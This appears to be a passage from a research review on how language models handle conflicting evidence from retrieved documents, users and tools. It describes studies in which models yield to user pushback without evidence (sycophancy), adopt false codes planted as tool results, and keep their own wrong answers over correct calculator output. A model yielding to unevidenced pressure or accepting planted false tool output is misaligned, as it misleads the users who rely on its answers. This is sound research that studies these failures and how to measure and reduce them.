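Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, trained four open models to judge their sources before answering. Using fewer than 1,000 labelled examples, they taught the models to write down whether each retrieved document supports an answer, identify how the documents disagree, and then answer or refuse. The models learned by imitating examples and were not rewarded for choosing the better source.

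Training made the models much better at recognising when the documents were insufficient. Mishra and colleagues measured this with an F1 score, which is high only if a model refuses when it should and seldom refuses otherwise. Untrained models scored at most 0.43 and trained models at least 0.82. The trained models correctly chose whether to answer or refuse on 93 to 98 per cent of questions, compared with 83 per cent for a system that never refuses.

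The trained models did not become consistently better at finding the truth. On questions with one right conclusion, they gave it more often in only 7 of 12 comparisons, about what chance would produce. Mishra and colleagues studied disagreement between documents rather than between a document and the model's memory, and only 37 of their 736 test questions involved misinformation. The training taught models when to refuse, which helps when the evidence is poor, but a model that accepts a convincing false document has no reason to refuse.

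Training against sycophancy can also make a model less likely to change its answer when it should. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) separates cases where a user pushes back without evidence from cases where the user's feedback contains evidence. Both training methods and methods applied while the model runs often improved the model's response in one case at the expense of the other, even when the researchers optimised for both.

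This is more troubling than the trade-off among peers. Hussain and Nielbo's right and wrong peers both made bare assertions, so the models had little basis for telling them apart. In this study, the prompt includes the evidence. The researchers found that yielding to pressure and responding to evidence depend on overlapping parts of the models, so suppressing one tends to weaken the other. Adjusting the models' internal states in a direction chosen to separate the two produced modest gains on TruthfulQA, which varied by model.

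### Search, calculators and proof checkers

If models struggle to tell right claims from wrong ones, a system can give them a way to check. Hussain and Nielbo predict that search or another tool would help even where reasoning fails, because the tool's result doesn't depend on the model completing a derivation. They have not tested this prediction.

*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) includes a small test in which Claude Opus 5 had to report invented code assignments, which it could not have learned in training. It adopted a false code presented as a tool result in 14 of 24 trials in the first run and 7 of 24 in the second. In a separate run, it could query a second tool that always returned the right assignment. It queried that tool in all 144 conversations, adopted none of the 96 false codes, and answered correctly in all 48 conversations where the claimed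 code was true.

That is perfect selectivity on questions beyond the model's competence. However, the verification run also differed in its instructions and in how it described the tools, so the checking tool may not be the only cause. The model was still deferring, but to a source that was always right. Kwon's agents did equally well when they could consult an accurate staff directory. Neither experiment shows what happens when the checking tool is wrong.

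Search is a less dependable check. It helped Korn's agentic system reject plain false passages on well-documented questions. But a search may return the same false claim, or it may find nothing else on the subject, as with Germain's hot-dog ranking.

A tool such as a calculator protects a model from a wrong sum in the context only if the model also accepts the tool's result when it contradicts the model's own reasoning. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) examined the errors of four models on four mathematical datasets. In every combination of model and dataset, at least 15 per cent of the errors occurred when the tool gave the right result but the model kept its own wrong answer.

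Proof checkers, programs that verify every step of a formal proof, offer a stricter test. A sound checker would reject any proof of a false BrokenMath theorem, provided that the theorem had been translated correctly into the checker's language. But rejecting a proof does not show that the theorem is false. A model that fails to prove a statement still has to find a counterexample or another disproof, or label the statement unresolved.
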